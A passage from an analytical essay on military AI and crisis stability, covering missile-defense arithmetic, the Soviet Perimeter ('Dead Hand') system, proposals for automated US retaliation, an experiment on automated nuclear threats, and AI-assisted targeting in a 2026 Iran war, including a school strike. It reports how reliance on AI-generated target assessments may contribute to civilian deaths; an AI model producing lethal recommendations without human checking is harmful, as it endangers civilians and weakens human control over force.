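Real drone swarms would follow this pattern if defenders could fill the air around a target with drones, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think is plausible but far from certain. Defending drones might be able to hover, coordinate closely, and fight several attackers in turn.

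They are more pessimistic about missile defense. A ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would interfere with one another. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting its missile and the ship fires two at each, 9% of the missiles get through. An attack with ten missiles then scores 0.9 hits on average, while an attack with 100 scores nine, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. So a ship's defenses, which look like the least threatening kind of automation, could let more missiles through as both sides build more missiles and interceptors.

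Large numbers of incoming weapons also make it harder for people to approve every shot. If an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, one person can approve 12 a minute, and a swarm of 300 drones arriving within a minute would require 25 operators. A commander can avoid this problem by approving the whole engagement at once, but that delegates the individual shots to the machine.

A shift toward defense isn't necessarily safe while it is happening. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attack advantage, they must pay for large forces to deter each other, and any war is large. An overwhelming attack advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. If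 drone defenses gradually catch up with drone attacks, rivals could go through the most expensive period before they reach the safest one.

### Measuring the balance

All this assumes that someone can tell whether offense or defense has the advantage, which critics of offense-defense theory doubt. The same weapon can favor either side depending on how well an army uses it. Tanks led the German breakthrough in France in 1940, but French tanks, properly concentrated in reserve, could have cut it off. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the advantage back to the defense, but later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis himself concluded that no firm judgment was possible. Judging the balance from a few years of drone warfare is likely to be similarly difficult.

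The political scientist Keir Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railways, improved artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He accepted that technology can occasionally favor one side, but concluded that leaders' perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. This is the more serious objection, because better measurement wouldn't resolve it.

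Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) had already argued, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, that critics exaggerated how hard the balance is to estimate. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending ones, the ratio is three to one. They account for skill and doctrine by asking what the ratio would be if both armies used their weapons well, and then treating any difference in competence separately.

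The ratio will vary within an era of technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that it can change with how much the defender has already spent, as in the drone example. It also varies with geography. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) defends the theory by tying it to the dominant military technology in its geographic setting. A swarm that could cripple a neighbor across a ten-mile strait may be useless against a country across an ocean.

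The question of whether AI favors attack or defense probably has no good general answer, though it may have a usable one for two particular rivals with known weapons in a known place. A leader in a crisis would also need to know the advantage of moving first, which Jervis counted as one part of the offense-defense balance but Glaser and Kaufmann treat as a separate concept.

### The option of backing down

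In Schelling's threshold, a frightened leader can only strike or wait. In 1989 Robert Powell analyzed nuclear crises in which a leader can also give in, and showed that an advantage to striking first isn't enough to make them unstable. A leader who fears an attack will give in if that is better for them than even a successful first strike.

The reason is easy to see with the last section's symbols: $F$ for the cost of striking by surprise, $M$ for the cost if both sides strike, and $p$ for the chance that the rival will. Let $L$ be the cost of backing down, and assume that backing down ends the crisis. Since a simultaneous war costs at least as much as a successful surprise attack, striking always costs at least $F$:

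$$pM + (1-p)F \;\ge\; F$$

If $F > L$, backing down is therefore better than striking, whatever the leader believes about the rival. The leader in the last section struck at a 50% chance of attack because the expected loss was 60 from striking and 70 from waiting. If the leader would lose 30 by backing down, and 40 even in a successful surprise attack, the leader now backs down. Both sides can work this out, so neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear.

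A secure second strike makes $F$ enormous, because the attacker loses its own cities even if its attack goes perfectly. Very few disputes are worth that loss. This is the main reason to think that fast machines matter much less between two states with survivable nuclear forces than between two states without them.

The result is weaker in conventional wars, where the side that attacks by surprise might suffer very little. If faster forces cut $F$ to 20, the leader in the example no longer has a guaranteed reason to prefer backing down. The same is true of a dictator who expects to be overthrown and killed after backing down, because his $L$ is very large.

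Backing down also takes time. Someone has to decide to do it and tell the rival, who then has to believe the message and stop. Two automated forces already shooting at each other could finish fighting before any of this happens. Survivable nuclear forces give leaders a strong reason not to start a war, but they don't give them time to back down once machines have started one.

### Who gains from automating

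Horowitz uses states' confidence in their second-strike capability to explain what they will automate. Automation can give a nuclear force speed and endurance but make it less reliable. A government that is sure it can retaliate doesn't need the speed, so automating would risk a mistake for very little benefit. One that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack might accept that risk. All else being equal, he expects states with more confidence in their second strike to be less likely to use AI dangerously.

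American and Russian behavior seems to fit this argument. In 2016 Robin Rand, who ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew because "I like the man in the loop". Russia has discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers and announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast, although Horowitz notes disagreement about how real the system is. He links Russia's interest to its belief that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be more tempted to automate.

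This evidence is limited, and other explanations fit it too. Horowitz adds that autocrats may want machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies that might feel insecure, so we can't tell from their choices which motive matters more. He treats the link between second-strike confidence and automation as a hypothesis to test in the coming years.

If he is right, a state that wants its rival to keep people in control of nuclear weapons should avoid threatening those weapons, including by being careful with technology that can track them. It could even mean tolerating some automation by the rival. Horowitz notes that uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months could make retaliation more reliable for a country with only a few nuclear platforms. But they would have no crew on board to make a judgment if something went wrong in a crisis.

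### Finding launchers and submarines

The case depends on nuclear forces remaining hard to destroy. Daryl Press and Lieber, the critic of offense-defense theory, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that these forces are becoming easier to destroy. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) States have traditionally protected their missiles by hardening or hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that more accurate weapons have defeated hardening and better sensors are eroding concealment.

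AI could help with the second part. Horowitz describes how drones might watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while software almost immediately combines their pictures with other intelligence. At sea, a country could put sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy's research office has run a project called Task Force Ocean, which collected ocean data and tried to train software to track things better than people can.

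Horowitz doubts that this would make a disarming strike possible. After finding a launcher, the attacker still has to send its location to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour for ten minutes could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometers, although roads and terrain would narrow that down. The attacker could keep watching the truck and steer the weapon in flight, but this requires more systems to work at once, against an enemy who is trying to hide.

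The attack also has to destroy every launcher. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about an 8% chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three survive. Even with a 99% chance against each launcher, at least one survives about 40% of the time. A leader who ordered an almost perfect attack would still have to accept a serious risk of losing a city.

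Submarines are even harder to track. An underwater drone must be quiet enough to follow one unnoticed and carry enough power to keep up. Radio signals don't travel well through seawater, so the drone would also struggle to report what it finds. Horowitz thinks watching even British or Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a huge number of sensors and advances in batteries and miniature electronics.

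Better AI would weaken some of these obstacles more than others. It can't change seawater and improves batteries only indirectly, but it could do a lot to combine faint signals and coordinate many weapons, which are large parts of the problem on land. Horowitz acknowledges that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. Such expectations are unreliable. In a 2017 survey he cites, AI researchers' estimates of when an algorithm could do mathematical research ranged from about 15 years away to almost 85. His argument therefore looks considerably safer for submarines than for mobile missiles.

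The size of the arsenal matters as well. An attacker has almost no chance of destroying hundreds of launchers and a dozen submarines at sea. But if a state has only 20 launchers and no submarines, an attacker might expect just one launcher to survive a strike that is 95% effective, and could hope that missile defenses would stop whatever it fired. A threatened state can build decoys and more launchers. In 1978 Jervis thought that protecting a second strike cost much less than threatening one. Lieber and Press give good reasons to doubt that this still holds everywhere, especially for poorer nuclear states.

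### When leaders only feel vulnerable

People who fear fast machine decisions reply, with good reason, that leaders act on how vulnerable they think they are. A government can't test whether its submarines would survive a real attack. If a rival announces a breakthrough in using AI to track submarines, the government may have no way to check the claim.

Jervis gave an example of how much perception can matter. In the 1950s the superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that an enemy could have destroyed on the ground, but their leaders didn't feel vulnerable. He thought the period would have been more dangerous if they had, because they would have felt greater pressure to strike first. AI could produce the opposite situation, in which leaders fear for forces that are actually safe.

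Frightened governments may then make themselves less safe. According to the *Introduction* to the collection that includes Horowitz's article, they might lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons, besides adopting launch on warning or authorizing commanders in advance. The *Introduction* also describes how an attacker might be tempted to destroy nuclear weapons with conventional drones or missiles, expecting the victim to hesitate before replying with nuclear ones. A state with surviving weapons could thus still fear that they no longer deter its rival.

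Uncertainty about AI restrains attackers too. A leader considering a disarming strike has to worry that the tracking software has missed some of the target's forces, while the target's leader has to worry that it may have found all of them. The attacker's doubt makes a deliberate disarming strike unlikely, but the target's fear gives it a reason to decide faster, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

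Governments can make their nuclear forces more survivable without slowing their machines. They can put more missiles at sea, spread out their launchers, or separate nuclear command systems from conventional ones. Horowitz argues that even a very fast conventional defeat wouldn't necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, since nuclear powers already plan for conventional wars that go badly. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one force could put the other at risk.

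The war in Ukraine offers some support for the view that secure arsenals limit what fast weapons can do. Russia and Ukraine have used drones, cyberattacks and advanced missiles on a large scale, and NATO countries have supplied Ukraine with weapons and intelligence, but no one had used nuclear weapons when the *Introduction* appeared in 2026. One interpretation it offers is that Russia and its Western opponents could seriously harm each other while both still feared nuclear escalation. But Russia and the United States have the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so their restraint is weak evidence about how a state with 20 launchers would behave.

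## The case that faster machines can steady a crisis

A president who has ten minutes to judge a missile warning is less likely to get it wrong than one who has six, and software can provide some of the extra time. Automated defenses could also steady a crisis by making a surprise attack fail, and automated retaliation could do so by leaving an enemy with nothing to gain from killing a country's leaders. These three uses need different machines and go wrong in different ways, so a government could reasonably want one and refuse another.

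### More of the warning time

Suppose missiles will arrive in 20 minutes. Sensors and analysts need 6 minutes to produce a credible warning, aides need 5 to reach and brief the president, and the order takes 3 to send and carry out. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come with a source.) The time left to think is:

$$D = 20 - (6 + 5 + 3) = 6$$

If software cuts detection from 6 minutes to 2, $D$ rises to 10, which gives the president two-thirds more time.

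In a missile alarm, a few minutes can be most of the time leaders have to decide how to respond. In January 1995 Russia's warning system picked up a research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his advisers followed its flight on their terminals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the alarm ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline.

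*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes where software might save time in missile warning. American warning systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, but people still interpret the results. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and identify connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor.

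Faster machines may help more by cross-checking sensors than by saving minutes. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor catches 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. When it goes off, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also goes off, the chance rises to about 91%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. A program that brings in the second reading within seconds could clear up most false alarms before anyone alerts the president.

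The sensors have to fail independently, though. If one program interprets both, a single bug can produce two convincing warnings. An enemy might also cause the mistake on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues warned that specially crafted data can make neural networks misidentify things with high confidence.

The larger worry is that governments may use the time they save to adopt riskier plans. Podvig (2025) recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They did so partly because they expected many of their missiles to survive an attack, and partly because their radars, all close to home, couldn't detect incoming missiles early enough. They planned instead to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. A few more minutes of warning would have made launch on warning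 more practical, and might have tempted them away from the safer plan.

Better warning could even let leaders decide before the enemy has fired. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, describe several options for the United States in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), an article for the website War on the Rocks. One option is to improve the surveillance that detects preparations for an attack, and pair it with a policy of striking first.

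Conventional targeting gives some reason to expect that militaries will use the time they save to act sooner. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets much faster than before. Agahi cites the February 28 attack that killed over 150 people at a school in Minab as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

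A government could protect the extra minutes that earlier warning provides with a rule that leaders may not order a launch any sooner than they could before. But rivals would find it hard to tell whether the rule existed, and a frightened leader could drop it.

### Defenses that make surprise fail

Fast defensive machines offer what strategists call deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack won't work. Strategists distinguish this from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards.

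Imagine 100 missiles heading for an air base that 20 hits would put out of action. The defenders can engage each missile for its last 40 seconds. An interceptor takes 10 seconds to fly out and show whether it hit, and it has a 50% chance. If a person needs another 10 seconds to approve each shot, the base gets two shots at each missile and 25 get through, which is enough to ground its aircraft. If the machine fires without waiting, it gets four shots and only about six get through. (The base also needs about 190 interceptors, or the extra speed is wasted.)

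An attacker who expects to fail has little reason to try. Deterrence by denial also doesn't require anyone to believe that the defender would carry out a suicidal threat.

But a shield also protects a country that attacks first. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced plans to use lasers and nuclear weapons in space to defend against Soviet missiles. Thompson (2009) explains in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that the Soviets thought no such shield could stop thousands of missiles at once, and that it therefore made sense only for stopping those left after an American first strike.

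A missile shield would protect the United States far better if it struck first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and the shield can stop 150. If the Soviet Union fires first, 850 get through and the shield makes little difference. If the United States fires first and destroys 850 on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 150. Thompson reports that Reagan's diaries and private letters show he wasn't planning a first strike. But his assurances did little to reassure the Soviet Union, since a government that was planning one would have said the same.

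This objection applies mainly to shields over cities, which weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. Guns and interceptors around missile launchers or air bases protect the owner's ability to retaliate without weakening the rival's. Automated defense is therefore most reassuring when it has a short range and stays next to the weapons it protects.

### Weapons that can't strike first

Another answer is to build a shield, or any other weapon, that its owner is technically unable to use for a first strike. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) revive this idea, which the engineer Eric Drexler called an "active shield" in 1987. They consider a future in which rivals might attack the United States first because they fear that powerful AI will let it overwhelm them. If American weapons could fire only after an enemy attack, rivals would have less to fear.

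They list demanding conditions. Rivals would have to be confident that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States wasn't building unrestricted replacements. The restricted weapons would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the unrestricted weapons would be enough for an attack.

The owner might also deceive the lock by feeding the weapon fake evidence of an attack, and an enemy might hide a real attack so that the weapon stays locked. When the two sides negotiate what counts as an attack, each has a reason to push for a test that it secretly knows how to fool.

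A geographic limit is much easier to implement than one that depends on who started a war, because the weapon only has to determine its location. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. Such a missile couldn't retaliate there, so a geographic limit suits interceptors and short-range drones much better than a nuclear deterrent.

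The precedent they cite is the permissive action link, a lock that stops people from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, ordered code locks for American nuclear weapons in 1962. But according to Thompson, the Strategic Air Command disliked the restriction and set all the codes to strings of zeros, which the Defense Department didn't discover until 1977. If a military can secretly defeat a lock that its own government wants, a foreign government will need very good inspections before it trusts such a lock.

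Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today. They add that it would help even if it worked imperfectly, as long as the weapons were likely to work in defense and likely to fail in a first strike.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Hidden missiles don't deter anyone if an enemy can kill everyone with the authority to launch them. This gives an attacker a reason to strike the leadership first, and gives leaders a reason to launch while they are still alive. A system that guarantees retaliation even if the leaders are dead would remove both reasons.

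The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand. In Thompson's account, it lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the war room of the General Staff, the top military command. If the link worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system shut down, since someone was presumably still alive to order a reply. If the link was down, authority to launch went to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.

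The bunker crew's role is the main point of dispute. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), an early public account, draws on interviews with Russians who designed and ran the system. It describes a small team that carried out mechanical procedures while the apparatus put together the launch order.

| Step | Person or machine |
|---|---|
| Switch the system on | Senior officials |
| Detect nuclear explosions | Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors |
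| Check for contact with the General Staff | Machine |
| Decide to launch | A person in the bunker (Thompson); the machine, with a small team present (Blair) |
| Send the order | Rockets that broadcast it in flight |
| Fire the surviving missiles | Machine, without local crews (Blair) |

The later steps did work in a test. Blair writes that on November 13, 1984, a rocket from the Kapustin Yar range relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched toward Kamchatka.

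Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that the high command had rejected several designs that needed no people at all. He stressed that the bunker crew could launch but didn't have to. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the crew had. He cites Soviet documents about a 1980s proposal to let the system launch automatically during a tense period, after warning the enemy that it was on. The documents show the leadership didn't support the idea and the system never ran that way. They are probably better evidence than interviews given years later, but they don't settle how much judgment the crew would have used.

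Perimeter may have calmed Soviet leaders. After the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. With Perimeter on, leaders could wait to see whether an ambiguous signal was real, because the Soviet Union would still retaliate if an attack killed them. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side.

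It is hard to know how much of the calm was due to Perimeter. Podvig treats it as one of several backup channels in a command system already designed to wait. One Soviet document he cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government satisfied with that result had little reason to hurry, even without Perimeter. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system can't have done much to deter an American attack.

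The United States got a similar guarantee mostly from people. It kept crews in the air who could order a launch if the command posts on the ground were destroyed, and it told the Soviet Union about them. Blair adds that American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

A guarantee of retaliation also doesn't necessarily end talk of striking first. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter works and has been improved. But in an interview quoted in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, he also said that Russia would have no choice but to adopt a preemptive doctrine if the United States deployed missiles in Europe.

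### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin think the United States may need an automated system of its own because warning times are shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive only six minutes after launch. In the earlier example, just briefing the president and sending the order took eight minutes.

Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the response that fit it, and direct the forces to carry it out. They say this would go far beyond Perimeter because the system would base its selection on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

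That difference undermines much of the case for the proposal. Perimeter could steady a crisis because it waited for nuclear explosions, which are much easier to confirm than distant launches. A system that assesses incoming missiles and retaliates before they land is launch on warning without a president making the decision, and it would act on the evidence most likely to be wrong.

Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI is no panacea, noting that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, while nobody can repeat a nuclear war. They also discuss a slower solution, putting missiles on roads and railways so that enough survive a surprise attack, but object that the United States would have to accept many American deaths before responding and might lose its leaders. But a machine that fires back wouldn't save those people either. It protects missiles that the United States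 might otherwise lose, and mobile launchers or submarines can do that without risking a launch on a false alarm.

### The Estonia experiment

An automated threat might also be more believable than a human one. An enemy may doubt that any sane leader would carry out a threat that would bring nuclear retaliation. A computer has no such reluctance unless someone programs it in. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Switching on the computer is like throwing your steering wheel out of the window so the other driver can see that you can't swerve.

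In *Delegating Destruction*, a research note in *International Organization*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this on the British public and members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

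They ran it three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. In February 2024, about 1,060 others did the same, with milder wording that no longer said a computer, rather than Putin, would have the final say. In October 2024, 117 MPs read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
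| Support for defying it | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The MPs became less willing to defy Russia without becoming more convinced that it would use nuclear weapons. This is odd, because under the theory the first change should result from the second. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either explanation could be true, but both differ somewhat from the steering-wheel argument.

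Respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, a government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing about having given up control, and that bluff would be easy to make. Although the confirmation made the threat more credible, 42% to 47% of the 2023 sample still supported defying it.

A more believable threat can help a country defend itself or seize another country. Suppose Russia threatens a nuclear attack if NATO defends Estonia. NATO values defending Estonia at 10 and rates the harm from a nuclear attack at 100. If NATO sees a 5% chance that Russia will carry out the threat, the expected loss is 5 and it intervenes. If automation raises that chance to 15%, the expected loss is 15 and NATO stays out. The same calculation would discourage an invader who valued a conquest at 10 from attacking a country with an automated deterrent.

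In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive. Its trigger makes it so, because a system that responds only to nuclear explosions at home is little use for blackmail. If a system instead responds to aircraft over newly occupied land, it protects the occupation. A government with such a system might be able to switch from the first trigger to the second by changing the software.

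### Carrying out mistakes

A machine that carries out a threat no matter what can also carry it out by mistake. RAND researchers list Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war.

Let $q$ be the chance of a deliberate attack during a crisis, $q'$ the lower chance once automated retaliation is in place, and $e$ the chance that the system launches in error. Automation makes nuclear war less likely only if

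$$e < q - q'$$

If a system cuts the chance of attack from 1% to 0.5%, it does more good than harm only if its error rate is below 0.5%. A country with submarines safely at sea might start with a chance of attack, $q$, of only 0.1%, so even a system that deterred every attack would do harm if its error rate were higher than that. Countries with vulnerable forces have the most to gain, but they are often poorer and may find it hardest to build reliable sensors. Nobody can measure the error rate, $e$, in advance. Blair thought the risk of Perimeter launching by accident was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

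A person in the bunker lowers the risk, though perhaps not by much. Thompson pressed Yarynich on this. The officer would be alone underground, trained to follow checklists, and every instrument would indicate that the country had been destroyed. Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged a Soviet missile warning to be false in 1983, at least had superiors he could call. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would press the button himself, he said he didn't know.

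The ability to call off a launch makes the system safer but the threat less believable. Patell and Guest face the same conflict in another of their ideas, a mechanism that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centers, if it detected an American first strike. An override would let an aggressive government escape the penalty, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous. They suggest that the mechanism could lock the assets for a limited time instead of destroying them, which would make a mistake easier to survive, though no similar option exists for a nuclear missile after launch.

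## Does automation speed up the decisions that win wars?

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within 24 hours they had hit more than 1,000 targets and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. American staffs used software called Maven Smart System to help choose targets and match them with weapons. Almost nine months later, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

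The argument that faster decisions reward striking first holds only if speed brings a military advantage, or at least if leaders believe it does. In Fearon's model, attacking first has to improve a state's chance of winning, and hitting more targets per day doesn't necessarily do that.

### What Maven did

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was the first to work on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the result. In 2024 the version used in the Middle East drew on 179 sources of data, such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The software draws a yellow box around a possible target. On one screen, a user can select the target and compare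 the aircraft within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result. Users can also search and summarize the material with the help of language models, so far Anthropic's Claude.

Automation mostly saves time on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analyzing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

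The clearest figures on staffing come from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Because the smaller cell only matched the older one, the exercises are better evidence that an army can target with fewer people than that it can target faster. The smaller cell also didn't face enemy fire or jamming of its data links.

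Comparisons of the whole campaign with earlier ones are harder to interpret. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, called the opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, it seems unlikely that Maven multiplied their capacity by ten. Cooper's comparison seems safer, but the increase he describes also reflects 23 years of improvements in aircraft and bombs.

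Cooper also said that AI had reduced work that took hours, sometimes days, to seconds, and that a human always made the final decision on what to strike and when (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance (Al-Monitor 2026).

If Cooper is right about the final decision, the campaign's fastest day happened with human approval in place. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but with 20 approvers on duty at all times, each would have almost half an hour per target. Nobody has published how many approvers there were. A military that wants more careful approval of targets like these can assign more people to it, which a ship's captain can't do with 15 seconds before a missile hits.

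### A thousand decisions made in advance

The first day is also a poor measure of decision speed, because the Americans had made many of the decisions long before. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. Military planners can spend years studying a deliberate target, which is a fixed site they choose ahead of time. On the day of the attack, they are limited mainly by how many aircraft and missiles they have ready.

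The pace fell after the opening. American forces made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. Over the whole 38-day air campaign they hit 13,000 targets, according to a talk by Stanley reported in Breaking Defense. That is about 340 a day, or about a third of the first day's rate. The drop shows that the war's most quoted number came from the first day, when much of the thinking was already done. It doesn't show that Maven was slow, because tired crews, shrinking stocks of munitions and a shortage of good targets could all explain it.

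Maven's speed probably mattered more against moving targets. Former officials explain in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, such as a person in hiding, and much less for fixed sites it already knows. Suppose a missile launcher stays in place for 20 minutes after firing. A force that needs 30 minutes to find it, pick a weapon and hit it will always be too late, while one that needs 10 will often succeed. In a case like this, deciding faster can determine whether the strike succeeds, but no public data show how many Iranian launchers American forces hit this way.

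### The school at Minab

On the first day, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southeastern Iran. The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), pieced together what happened from satellite images, video and interviews.

The school was in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. The building had been part of the base until the authorities fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families.

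Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that Saturday morning. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a ride to two relatives, aged 6 and 7, who told him their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

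Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name. They included 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 26 members of the school's staff. The group puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

An American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as 2019. A US official told the Associated Press that agencies hadn't shared this finding widely enough, and that the people who developed targets didn't know about it. The Pentagon keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that was updating the list, said that everyone knew it was out of date, and that the update stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

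Reviewers and senior officers had later chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to compare them with older pictures to notice the change. CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, found that senior officers had bypassed database warnings that information about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the officers did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

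The United States and Israel had chosen the date of the attack, so they had largely set their own deadline. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the old record, and the error had already gone uncorrected for years when there was no rush.

How much AI contributed to the mistake is still unclear. Agahi blames overreliance on AI, and O'Connor cites media reports that list this as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target lists, and say AI might have caught the mistake, since even a simple internet search turned up the school. As of late November, the Pentagon hadn't released its findings. The evidence for outdated intelligence and ignored warnings is much stronger than the evidence for a bad machine recommendation, partly because the compound was on a list prepared in advance.

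Software can still make errors in a target list more deadly by speeding up strikes. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a force that hits 50 targets a day makes a mistake about every two days, so it has some time to notice the first before it makes the second. A force that hits 1,000 targets a day makes about ten mistakes on the first day. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that just copies existing military practices can speed up that kind of error.

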